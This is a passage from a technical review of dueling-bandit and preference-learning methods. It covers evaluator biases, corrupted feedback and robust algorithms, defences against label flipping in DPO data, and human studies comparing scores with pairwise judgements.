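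The consecutive method is the most exposed to order effects because the new option always comes last. If the later option gets a bonus of 0.5 in each duel, the error adds up along the chain, and the tenth option could appear 4.5 units better relative to the first than it really is. Erarslan and colleagues state that their model does not include order effects.

Comparing each trial with the best so far avoids this chain, but an evaluator who favours novelty will replace the best option too readily. TuRPBO would then move its search box to the wrong place. In CrashPBO, one unfair crash report counts as a loss against every successful trial. The conservative algorithm can also break its quality guarantee because it calculates its safety budget from the same biased answers.

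## Which biases survive comparison, and what can be done about them?

When a person compares two options, some of that person's biases cancel and others do not. Write the probability that the option shown first wins as

P(first wins) = s(f(x₁) − f(x₂) + h + g(x₁) − g(x₂)).

Here h is an advantage for whichever option comes first, and g(x) is a bonus the evaluator gives option x for reasons unrelated to its real value. A judge's general strictness, such as taking two points off every wine, does not appear in the formula because it lowers both options equally. Fatigue that makes the answers more random flattens the link function, so the learner needs more duels, but the better option still wins more than half of them. The effects h and g do not cancel in a single duel. The learner also has to handle evaluators who often answer wrongly and people who alter the answers.

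### Order effects

Tossing a coin to decide which option comes first keeps the better option ahead on average. Suppose A leads B by 0.2 and the first option gets a bonus of 0.8. Under the logistic link, A wins 73.1% of duels when it comes first and 35.4% when it comes second. The average is 54.3%, compared with 55.0% for an unbiased evaluator.

This works for every link function of the kind used here. If A leads by z, its average win rate is

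½ + ½[s(h + z) − s(h − z)].

Since s always rises, the bracket is positive exactly when z is positive. Random order therefore keeps the ranking right, but the order effect still moves the average win rate closer to 50%. In the example, the learner needs about 36% more duels to detect A's lead than it would without the effect. With an order effect of 4, A's average win rate is only 50.4%, and the learner needs about 200 times as many duels as without it.

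A learner that records the order of each pair can do much better than one that only counts wins. If the log-odds of A winning are 1.0 when it comes first and −0.6 when it comes second, half their sum (0.2) is A's true lead and half their difference (0.8) is the order effect, h. An order effect of 4 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 200 if the learner only counts wins, but by about 14 if it fits h as another unknown in the model.

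As with scores, the coin toss fails if the advantage of coming first depends on the option. Suppose A has a strong aftertaste that spoils whatever comes next, so it gains 0.8 by going first, while B gains only 0.2. Even if A is truly worse by 0.2, it wins 64.6% of duels when it comes first and 40.1% when it comes second, for an average of 52.3%. The difference between the two bonuses acts as a bonus for A. No choice of order removes it, but a longer pause or a glass of water between tastings might.

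Software can create an order effect even when the evaluator has none. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Yi, Kang and Li, 2024) describes a shopper who is looking at product A when the shop suggests product B. The shop records a win for B if the shopper switches, and until then it counts A as the winner, so it cannot distinguish a shopper who has rejected B from one who will switch later. In advertising data the paper cites, 35% of responses arrived within an hour, while 13% arrived only after two weeks.

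Suppose shoppers prefer B in 60% of cases, but only half of all answers have arrived so far. B then has a recorded win rate of 30% and looks worse than A. If the shop knows the distribution of delays, it can divide 30% by 0.5 to recover the true rate of 60%. Yi and colleagues build this correction into RUCB and widen its confidence intervals accordingly, in this case by a factor of two. Another of their algorithms requires only the average delay.

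### A taste tied to the option

The bonus g(x) is a much harder problem. Suppose an evaluator prefers longer written answers regardless of their content. This evaluator chooses according to f + g. An unbiased evaluator whose true utility was f + g would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so no algorithm can tell the two apart, however many duels it runs.

Subtracting scores does not remove g either. The learner ends up with the option that maximises f + g, and that option's true utility falls short of the best by at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of g. For example, if every 100 words add 0.2 to an answer's appeal, a 400-word answer with utility 0.6 beats a 100-word answer with utility 1 in 55% of duels, and the learner loses 0.4 in utility by choosing the longer answer.

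To do better, the learner needs information from outside the duels. One approach is to compare only answers of equal length, so that the preference for length cancels out. This gives a reliable ranking of the short answers and another of the long ones, but it does not show how the two groups compare. That requires further information, such as a few comparisons by an expert known not to care about length.

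Another approach is to assume a formula for the real value. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022) studies scores in which every option from one group receives the same unfair bonus or penalty. The learner is given each option's group and models the option's real value as a weighted sum of other known features. It can estimate the unfair amount as a separate coefficient, provided the features do not determine the group. The worst-case regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of the usual √T, because the learner has to keep trying poor options to measure the bias.

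This correction assumes that the group has no value of its own, which cannot be tested with the data. Long answers may sometimes be better because they contain more, and a regression that treats the whole effect of length as bias would then penalise them for a real advantage.

### Evaluators who are often wrong

Some evaluators are simply less reliable than others, with no particular taste. Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, give each evaluator m a number η_m, the probability of reporting the true preference. If option i truly beats option j with probability p, evaluator m reports a win for i with probability

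q = η_m·p + (1 − η_m)(1 − p).

With η = 0.8 and p = 0.7, this gives 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. A learner that knows η can undo the distortion:

p = (q − (1 − η)) / (2η − 1) = (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7.

The correction divides by 2η − 1, so it also magnifies random errors in the observed share. With η = 0.8 the errors grow by a factor of 1.67, and the learner needs about 2.8 times as many duels as with a perfect evaluator. With η = 0.55 it needs about 100 times as many. At η = 0.5 the observed share is one half whatever the true share is, so the answers give no information about which option is preferred.

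An evaluator who is nearly always wrong is as useful as one who is nearly always right, if η is known. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.7, the observed share is 0.34, and the formula recovers 0.7. This evaluator is more informative than the one with η = 0.8.

To combine several evaluators, Tang and colleagues weight each one by 2η − 1. Suppose three evaluators have η = 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, and the true rate is again 0.7. Their observed shares are 0.66, 0.38 and 0.50. The plain average is 0.51, close to a tie. The weights are 0.8, −0.6 and 0, so the method reverses the contrarian's answers and ignores the evaluator who is guessing. The weighted estimate is 0.7.

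If every evaluator had the same η above one half, the learner could skip the correction, because all margins would shrink by the same factor. The correction matters when different pairs go to evaluators with different η. For example, an option that truly wins 80% of its duels appears to win 56% if its evaluators have η = 0.6. An option that truly wins 70% appears to win 66% if its evaluators have η = 0.9, so it looks like the better option unless the learner applies the correction.

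The formula does not account for how many answers each evaluator has given. An evaluator with five answers about a pair counts as much as an equally reliable one with five hundred. Also weighting by the number of answers would make the estimate less noisy.

### The regret bound, and the case of unknown reliability

The learner's target is the Borda winner. In each round it adds a margin of error to every estimated win rate and shows the two options with the highest optimistic Borda scores. Tang and colleagues bound the average regret per round by a quantity of order

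√(B·log T / T) / Γ,

where B is the number of reliability levels among the evaluators and Γ is the average of (2η − 1)². Reliable evaluators and known contrarians both raise Γ and so lower the bound.

This bound conflicts with an earlier result. With one evaluator who is always right, B and Γ both equal 1, so total regret would grow like √(T log T). But Saha and colleagues proved that regret against the Borda winner must grow like T^(2/3) in the worst case, even if preferences never change, so the new bound cannot hold for every preference matrix. It probably fails because the margin of error for a pair shrinks only when the learner shows that pair, and a learner with low regret rarely shows the bad options.

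In experiments, which do not depend on the bound, the algorithms reduced regret by up to 86.9% compared with other methods. They helped most when evaluators were more biased and when the options were similar.

When the values of η are unknown, the learner has to estimate them together with the preferences. The formula for q can also be written as

2q − 1 = (2η − 1)(2p − 1),

so the data reveal only the product of reliability and preference. If we replace every η by 1 − η and every p by 1 − p, both factors change sign and the product stays the same. A world in which every evaluator is a contrarian and every preference is reversed therefore fits the data exactly as well as the true one. In the example, η = 0.2 and p = 0.3 also give a share of 0.62.

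The sizes of the margins are uncertain too, since η = 0.9 and p = 0.65 again give 0.62. A wrong sign matters more because it reverses the whole ranking, while multiplying all margins by the same positive number leaves the best option unchanged.

Tang and colleagues alternately estimate the preferences from the current values of η and update each η from the estimated preferences. A penalty keeps each η close to a starting guess. If the guess is above one half, the penalty favours the solution in which people are mostly right. Their regret bound for this case has the same form plus an error term, and the average regret tends to zero only if that error fades over time.

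A learner can also determine the sign by asking questions with known answers. An evaluator with η = 0.8 answers at least six of ten such questions correctly about 97% of the time. The check is only valid if people are about as reliable on these questions as on the real ones, which may not be true if the known answers are obvious.

None of these methods detects a bias that all evaluators share. If everyone favours long answers, their judgements will agree, and a method that infers reliability from agreement will rate them all as reliable.

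### When evaluators really disagree

The model with η assumes one true preference and treats any departure from it as a mistake. But a person who keeps voting against the majority may want something different. The formula reverses a contrarian's answers, so it would then count that person's vote for one dish as a vote for another.

Ahmed and Ghasemi (2026), in *Multi-User Dueling Bandits*, assume instead that each user has their own preference matrix and Condorcet winner. All users answer every duel. A user's score for an option is twice the probability that the option beats that user's favourite, so the favourite scores 1. The goal is to maximise the product of the users' scores, known as Nash social welfare, which is low whenever any user's score is low.

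Suppose a canteen has three regular customers. Dish A scores 1, 1 and 0.2 with them, and dish C scores 0.7 with each. A has the higher average score, 0.73 against 0.70, but C has the higher product of scores, 0.343 against 0.2. Serving A every day would please two customers and leave the third with a dish they dislike.

This kind of fairness slows learning, because to find out how much a user likes a dish, the learner has to serve it alongside that user's favourite, which everyone else may hate. Ahmed and Ghasemi prove that with K options and D users, worst-case regret must grow at least like T^(2/3)·min(K, D)^(1/3). Their two algorithms match the growth in T, up to logarithmic factors.

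When each user can receive something different, no compromise is needed. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) describes CODuel, a method for users who each arrive once and compare answers from a language model. CODuel learns which kinds of preferences are common from earlier users' choices, then uses a new user's choices to work out which of these fit, so it does not have to learn each person's preferences from scratch.

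### Answers that someone has altered

A company may pay people to vote for its product, or a malicious user may give false answers. Research on this problem usually measures the damage by the corruption level C, the number of answers altered over the whole run. *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) gives an algorithm for short lists of options that does not need to know C.

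Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, give the algorithm's regret bound as K²·C/Δmin plus a term that does not depend on C, where K is the number of options, C the number of altered answers and Δmin the winner's smallest margin. Saha and Gaillard's algorithm, Versatile-DB, reduces the corruption term to C. With ten options and a smallest margin of 0.1, each altered answer adds about 1,000 to the first bound and about 1 to the second, ignoring constants.

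How much an adversary can do depends on when it has to act. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), a paper on ordinary bandits, uses the standard terms: a weak adversary decides how it would corrupt every option before the learner draws one, while a strong adversary decides after seeing which option the learner drew. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the adversary has to act before the learner picks its pair. Di and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because someone who falsifies an answer usually knows the question.

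Their own algorithm, Robust Contextual Dueling Bandits (RCDB), deals with a strong adversary. It assumes that utility is a weighted sum of d known features and fits the weights by logistic regression. It does not try to work out which answers are false. Instead, it limits how far any single answer can move the estimate. Each duel gets the weight

w = min(1, α / uncertainty of the duel),

where the uncertainty is high if the learner has seen few similar duels. An answer to an unfamiliar question would otherwise have a large influence because there is little other evidence to balance it.

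Suppose the learner repeats the same duel with α = 0.2, and the uncertainty is 1/√(1 + W), where W is the total weight of the answers so far. The first answer gets one fifth of the normal weight. Later answers get more weight as evidence accumulates, reaching the full weight of 1 after about 40 duels.

With this rule, each altered answer can shift the estimate by at most α, measured relative to the estimate's uncertainty, so C altered answers can shift it by at most α·C. Setting α to about √d/C limits the total shift to about √d, roughly the size of the ordinary statistical error. The drawback is that the rule also gives less weight to honest answers to unfamiliar questions.

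The resulting regret is of order κ·(d√T + d·C), up to logarithmic factors, where κ is again the largest value of one over the slope of the link. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this for general link functions. The two terms are equal when C = √T, so in 10,000 duels, 100 altered answers add about as much regret as learning the preferences does.

For the logistic link, a second version of the algorithm removes κ from the √T term. The factor κ remains in the corruption term because a strong adversary can alter the answers to one-sided duels, where a rare upset is very informative.

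RCDB needs an upper limit on C, set in advance. If C stays below that limit, the regret bound holds with the limit in place of C. If C exceeds it, regret can grow in proportion to T. A limit of √T is a natural choice because it does not change the order of the bound. A much higher limit makes the algorithm perform worse when all the answers are honest. Earlier work on ordinary bandits showed that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off against a strong adversary.

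In simulations with 32 options, five features and 2,000 duels, 45 of them with altered answers, RCDB had lower regret than three standard methods under four patterns of alteration. The researchers tuned the standard methods separately for each pattern, while RCDB's setting depended only on C. When they varied C from 20 to 200, regret rose linearly, as the theory predicts.

*Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) extends the method to answers that arrive late and may be false. The regret is of order d(√T + C + D), where D is the average delay if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary controls them. The same weighting rule handles both problems, with C + D in place of C.

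The algorithm computes the weights from all the duels it has shown, including those not yet answered, so withholding answers cannot change them. A standard analysis based only on the answers received would give a term of order C·D. In Oh's simulations, C was 25 and D was 100, so the product is 2,500 while the sum is 125. Over ten runs, the new method had lower regret than RCDB.

Oh warns that such methods can filter out the legitimate views of a minority. The weighting rule does not depend on which option won, so it does not penalise people for disagreeing. But it gives less weight to unusual comparisons, and people with unusual needs are the most likely to be asked to make them.

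### Errors that fade with experience

Treating ordinary people as adversaries may be too pessimistic. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, assume instead that people misjudge the difference between two options but get better with practice. The error in round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ = 0.75 and the constant is 1, the error is at most 1 in the first round and 0.1 in round 10,000.

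Such an error is much milder than a false answer. In a duel between equally good options, a shift of 0.1 changes the win probability only from 50% to 52.5%. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless prove that, in the worst case, regret must grow at least like d·max(√T, T^ρ), even if the learner knows ρ. This is the same rate as for arbitrary corruption with a total of T^ρ.

An error of a given size can hide any utility difference smaller than itself. A learner can therefore lose about that much in every round, and the losses add up to the order of T^ρ. With ρ = 0.75, T^ρ is 1,000 by round 10,000, compared with 100 for √T. The errors shrink over time, but so do the differences the learner still has to detect.

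RoSMID searches a continuous space for the maximum of a single-peaked utility function. It works much like Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, but takes smaller steps when the expected errors are larger, so that no wrong answer moves it far. With ρ = 0.75 and 100,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 18 times smaller than without errors. The regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

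If ρ is unknown, the user has to choose how cautious to be. The standard learning rate keeps average regret shrinking as long as ρ is below 0.75. A smaller rate tolerates more error, but Cheng and colleagues show that it also raises regret when there are no errors. In their simulations, RoSMID did best, and Sparring performed comparably, although it has no guarantee in this setting.

The model describes people who improve as they go. It does not fit evaluators who get tired or bored, since their errors would grow.

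### Why a constant bias does less harm than altered answers

All these guarantees fail if someone alters a fixed share of the answers, because C then grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret. A better algorithm would not help, because an adversary who can alter 5% of the answers to a duel can make true win rates of 55% and 45% both look like 50%, so the learner cannot identify the better option.

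The damage is limited, though, because altering 5% of a duel's answers cannot make an option that wins 70% of the time look like the loser. A learner that allows for such alterations can still rule out clearly bad options, but it cannot find the best of several close ones.

By contrast, Kirschner and Krause's method can handle an additive bias of 10 in every round. Over 10,000 rounds the bias totals 100,000, far more than any of the corruption bounds allows. The table shows what each kind of adversary can do.

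| | When it acts | Can it treat options differently? | What has to be limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive bias | Before the learner draws | No | The bias in each round, or its drift |
| Weak adversary | Before the learner draws | Yes | The total over all rounds |
| Strong adversary | After the learner draws | Yes | The total over all rounds |

The difference depends on whether the adversary can single out options. A weak adversary can lower the score of one good option in every round, which has the same effect as the evaluator's taste g(x). Timing alone does not explain the difference, because additive bias and a weak adversary both have to act before the draw.

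The same distinction applies to binary answers. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, regardless of which options are compared, then η = 0.9, all margins shrink by a fifth, and the learner needs about 1.6 times as many duels. If someone can choose which 10% to falsify, they can hide any lead of up to ten percentage points.

Scores still have an advantage over choices when an evaluator strongly favours whatever comes first. Suppose the first option gets a bonus of 10 and the true difference is 0.2. If each score has a noise variance of 1 and the order is random, the bonus raises the variance of a score difference from 2 to 102, so the learner needs about 51 times as many pairs as with an unbiased evaluator. With choices, the first option wins almost every duel, so a learner that only counts wins would need about 30 million times as many duels as it would without the bias.

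Dueling-EXP3, by Saha and colleagues, needs no limit on the adversary because its target is the Borda winner of the preferences that generated the answers. If the adversary altered those preferences, the guarantee still holds, but the winner may be the option the adversary wanted.

### Defending a fixed set of comparisons

Developers of language models often train on a fixed collection of comparisons, in which people have marked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The learner cannot repeat the comparisons to check whether someone has swapped some of the labels.

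Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose two defences for a dataset with at most K swapped labels. For a simple class of models, they can calculate before training how much swapping each label would change the direction of learning. This amount depends only on how different the two responses are, not on whether the label is correct. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest potential effect, while Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. Like RCDB, both methods limit the influence of each comparison without guessing which labels are false.

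Their analysis separates the error that the defence causes by discarding good data from the error caused by swapped labels that remain. Suppose K = 20 and there are 1,000 pairs, of which 20 have a potential effect of 2 each and the rest 0.5 each. The error is bounded by 0.05 from trimming and about 0.01 from remaining swaps, for a total of about 0.06. Without any defence, the worst 20 swaps would cause an error of at most 20·2/1,000 = 0.04.

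This holds beyond the example because the formula for the total always includes the worst-case error without a defence and adds further terms to it, so it cannot show that trimming helps. The actual error from trimming may be much smaller than its bound, so the experiments are better evidence. On three public preference datasets, Yang and colleagues found that removing pairs helped most when the swapped labels were concentrated among the pairs with the greatest potential effect. Lowering the weights gave a more gradual trade-off between protection and lost data.

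## Are people's comparisons more reliable than their scores?

People's comparisons are usually more reliable than their scores, but often only slightly. Part of this advantage arises because comparison studies collect more answers, and a careful scoring procedure can remove much of the rest.

The idea that people compare more reliably than they score goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. *Comparative judgement in education research* gives the example of weights, where people differ in their estimates of how heavy an object is but agree on which of two objects is heavier. Schools and exam boards now apply the idea to essays. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, point out that the use of comparative judgement is spreading, even to high-stakes tests, despite relatively little research. The best evidence comes from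 experiments in which people both score and compare the same items.

### Agreement and repeatability

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three genres. The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs per genre on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

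To compare the two methods, the researchers converted the scores into comparisons. If an expert gave one painting a 4 and another a 3, the first counted as the winner. Agreement between the experts, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 at chance level, 1 when everyone agrees), was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted scores. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when their scores were converted.

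The five-point scale probably explains part of this gap, because it makes experts give many paintings the same score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where annotators scored two language model answers on a five-point scale and then said which they preferred. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

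Professional translators agreed with each other only slightly more when they chose between translations than when they scored them. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three people judge each translation in three formats. They first marked the errors in one translation at a time, which produced a score. In the second format, they saw two translations and said which was better. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement with 0 at chance level, rose only from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Alpha was highest in the third format, at 0.251 and 0.359, when they saw both translations but still had to examine each one closely to mark its errors.

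People also tend to repeat their comparisons more consistently than their scores. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, six observers judged the quality of medical scans twice with each method. The correlation between an observer's two sets of judgements averaged 0.32 for scores and 0.53 for comparisons. Four observers were more consistent with comparisons, one was equally consistent with both methods, and one was less consistent with comparisons, with a correlation of 0.08 compared with 0.34 for scores.

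*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* reports a similar gain when people picked the most and least attractive face from a set. Their results correlated at 0.76 between two sessions, compared with 0.63 for people who gave ratings. But when the researchers averaged over all participants, the two methods ranked the faces almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. The choice of method therefore matters most when few people are judging.

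### Accuracy

Checking people's answers against known facts is a stronger test than checking whether they agree, since people can agree and still be wrong. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) and *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) report experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each task had 10 to 25 items, and in one task workers judged the ages of people in photographs. Some workers compared items directly, while others scored them one at a time. When the researchers converted the scores into comparisons, they very often found more errors than in the direct comparisons. If people compared two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting, the error rates should have been about the same.

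In the largest recent test, *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers scored the answers against detailed criteria for some tasks and chose between pairs of answers for others. They favoured the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time when choosing between pairs, but only 54.2% of the time when scoring.

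However, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. In a follow-up, twelve of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after the researchers replaced each weaker answer with a version longer than the better one. The share of choices for the better answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the better answer gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter, the lawyers would choose it about 57% of the time when lengths are equal. That is close to the 54.2% for scores, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs. The new versions may also have differed in more than length, and longer legal answers can be better because they cover more. Even so, the experiment provides little firm evidence that the lawyers judged quality better when choosing than when scoring.

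### Comparing, or just collecting more answers?

Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested whether comparison itself improves judgement. They used 150 English essays from a school exam. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay out of 40, and 16 others had compared random pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. They measured success by how well the results predicted the same pupils' marks in other English assessments.

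Comparisons predicted these marks better than one examiner's raw mark did. Almost half of that advantage disappeared when Benton and Gallacher adjusted for how strict each examiner was and how widely their marks varied.

The researchers then replaced every real comparison with an artificial one based on marks. They took the marks that one examiner had given the two essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner. These artificial comparisons predicted the other results about as well as the real ones. In this study, then, comparisons did better than single marks because there were more judgements per essay and a statistical model combined them.

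The artificial comparisons closely resemble Kirschner and Krause's two-point method, except that they keep only the sign of the difference. Benton and Gallacher's result suggests that a learner can use scores instead of comparisons without losing much, at least when the scale is fine enough. Marks out of 40 produce far fewer ties than scores from 1 to 5, which may be why direct comparison helped with the paintings but not the essays.

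A single comparison is often quicker than a single score, as the table shows.

| Task | One score | One comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Legal answers | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| School essays | About 7 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Beauty of abstract art | 25 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Chinese paintings | 12 to 46 seconds | 21 to 28 seconds |

The figures for abstract art come from five raters in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026). Comparison improved agreement for some of them and reduced it for others. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that eight people's comparisons were more reliable than their scores, but it found no significant time saving. Each comparison required them to read twice as much text.

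But a ranking needs many comparisons per item. Comparing the essays took more than 20 minutes per essay, about as long as having three examiners mark it, and the resulting ranking predicted other results only as well as two marks per essay did. The painting experts spent about 7 hours scoring and 108 hours comparing. One expert's comparisons took about 7 hours and correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' scores took about an hour and a half in total and correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. Dueling-bandit algorithms try to reduce the number of comparisons by choosing which pairs to compare, whereas these studies fixed the pairs in advance or drew them at random.

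### How scores shift

The additive-bias model assumes that an evaluator's standards move up or down by the same amount for every option. Differences between raters only partly fit this assumption. The painting experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, although they could look at reference paintings for the score levels at any time. Some of this spread may come from differences between the paintings, because each genre had its own experts. The experts also differed in how much of the scale they used: 1s and 5s made up 10% of one expert's scores and 81% of another's. Subtracting one of an expert's scores from another removes the effect of that expert's general strictness, but the differences will still be larger for an expert who uses the extremes more.

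Such differences are not inevitable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 answers from language models, and the correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967.

One person's standards can also change over time. One reason, according to *Adaptive comparison matrix*, is that raters don't know at the start how good or bad the items will get, so they may have to adjust how they use the scale as they go. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers as annoying or not. One of them labelled 5.6% of the passages from recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which came on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. This suits the two-point method, since scoring both options in the same session would avoid the jump.

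*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) also points to changes between sessions. Three people labelled the sentiment of tweets. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.33 higher for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other than for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. This fits a drifting standard, but they may also have been more attentive in some sessions than in others.

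The two-point method fails if the first option changes how the evaluator scores the second. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) measured a related effect among people scoring several translations on one screen. A translation scored on average 0.5 points lower on a 100-point scale when a stronger system's translation was on the same screen. This effect is small, but a strong aftertaste could easily have a larger one when people taste food or drink.

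Much of the variation in scores is less orderly than drift. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined 683 pairs of nearly identical chatbot exchanges, with both exchanges in each pair scored by the same person. In 136 of the pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Subtraction can't remove such errors, so the learner has to average them out over many scores.

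### Order, length and style

The order of written answers has only a small effect on which one people choose. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models side by side. The answer in the first position won 49.94% of the votes. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people ranked four answers shown in random order, and the answer shown last came top 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

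Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Order may explain only part of this difference, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Even if order explains all of it, the advantage of coming second is only 0.13 on the logistic scale. With random order, the learner would then need about 1% more duels to separate two close options. The effect could be larger in tastings and other tasks where people try one option after another.

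Length and layout have more influence. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer of two answers won 72% of 999 votes. The effect was weaker in the French data after Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for which model wrote each answer and for other features of style. An answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to 52%. The corresponding increases in odds were 11.0% for bold text and 16.8% for a more varied vocabulary.

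These are correlations, and voters may prefer longer answers because they are more complete. Adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured ability any better. We can't tell from the votes alone how much of the preference for length is bias, and the same is true of any preference for a feature of the options themselves.

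A preference for length isn't unique to comparisons either. In Benton and Gallacher's study, very short essays did badly and very long ones did no better than average, whether examiners marked or compared them. Language models that act as judges favour length more than people do, by an average of 4.7 percentage points in *PRIMEAPE* (2026).

There is less evidence on tone. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people chose had a slightly more positive tone than those they rejected, and that politeness and sentiment each had limited influence. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people and the models trained to predict their preferences favour agreeable answers to a similar degree, but the models favour vague answers much more than people do. Neither result isolates the effect of a confident tone, which would require comparing answers that differ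 only in how sure they sound.

### Do people behave as the dueling-bandit model assumes?

The model assumes stable utilities, a fixed link function and independent answers.

**Stable utility** is a reasonable approximation within a single task. Cycles and similar inconsistencies, which no set of utilities can fit, occurred in only 0.10% to 4.47% of each painting expert's triples. Random choices without ties would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Even someone with stable utilities would produce a few inconsistencies through random error.

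The utilities people express can depend on how they are asked. Ghafouri and colleagues describe experiments from 1971 in which people chose option A over option B but rated B higher. A learner that mixes scores and choices may therefore be combining answers about two different utilities.

**The link function** has roughly the right shape, since people are less consistent when options are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They favoured the same answer 58.6% of the time if their first preference had been slight and 73.9% if it had been strong, but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44.0% of the time but chose opposite winners in only 10% of cases, so most of their disagreements involved one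 person calling a tie. This supports giving evaluators a "no difference" option.

The 73.9% is low for strong preferences, because under a logistic link, someone who strongly prefers one option should almost always choose it again. If people sometimes change their minds or stop paying attention, they will choose the other option more often than the model predicts, and an algorithm that treats such a choice as rare and very informative will give it too much weight.

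The link also varies between people, and may vary over time. The six observers who compared the medical scans had repeatability ranging from 0.08 to 0.83, so one steepness wouldn't suit them all. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined 2,571 online workers who labelled photographs. Their accuracy averaged 94.9%, but for some it changed considerably during a session. One worker improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. This was a labelling task, but attention could vary in the same way during comparisons. Fatigue doesn't always show, though. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories, and one, a professional reader, kept a steady pace with no sign of rushing.

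Independence is the least realistic assumption when one person answers every question. In the tweet study, two of the three people gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, which suggests they had started to answer automatically. The painting experts gave the same answer to 78% to 93% of repeated pairs, but some may have remembered their first choice, since a repeat could come after only ten other pairs.

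A learner that treats remembered answers as new evidence becomes confident too quickly. By the earlier calculation, establishing that an option wins 73% of the time takes about 56 independent duels. Asking one taster the same question 56 times would mostly measure how well the taster remembers the first answer. Independent answers could come from 56 different tasters, but they would show the group's preference, which an individual taster may not share.

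## What happened when these methods were used with people and on language models?

A volunteer can make perhaps a few dozen comparisons in one session, far fewer than the thousands used in many simulations. Two recent trials worked within that limit, one with people walking in an exoskeleton and one with designers of banner advertisements. Developers of language models need thousands of comparisons, and researchers testing ways to choose which comparisons to make often use a second model's answers in place of a person's.

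### Exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that helps its wearer move. People differ in how much help feels right and when in the stride it should come. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3.8-kilogram hip exoskeleton. Its motors follow a force curve over each stride, and six settings fix the timing and strength of three points on that curve.

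Five healthy adults in their twenties, who already knew the device, walked on a treadmill, tried two settings at a time and said which they preferred. Each run had 20 comparisons, and participants completed runs at three walking speeds. The algorithm uses Chu and Ghahramani's preference model. It picks both settings by an upper-confidence-bound rule, giving uncertainty more weight for one than for the other. It draws 90% of its candidates from near the settings it already rates highly, and the rest at random. If a participant had no preference, the algorithm recorded one win for each setting.

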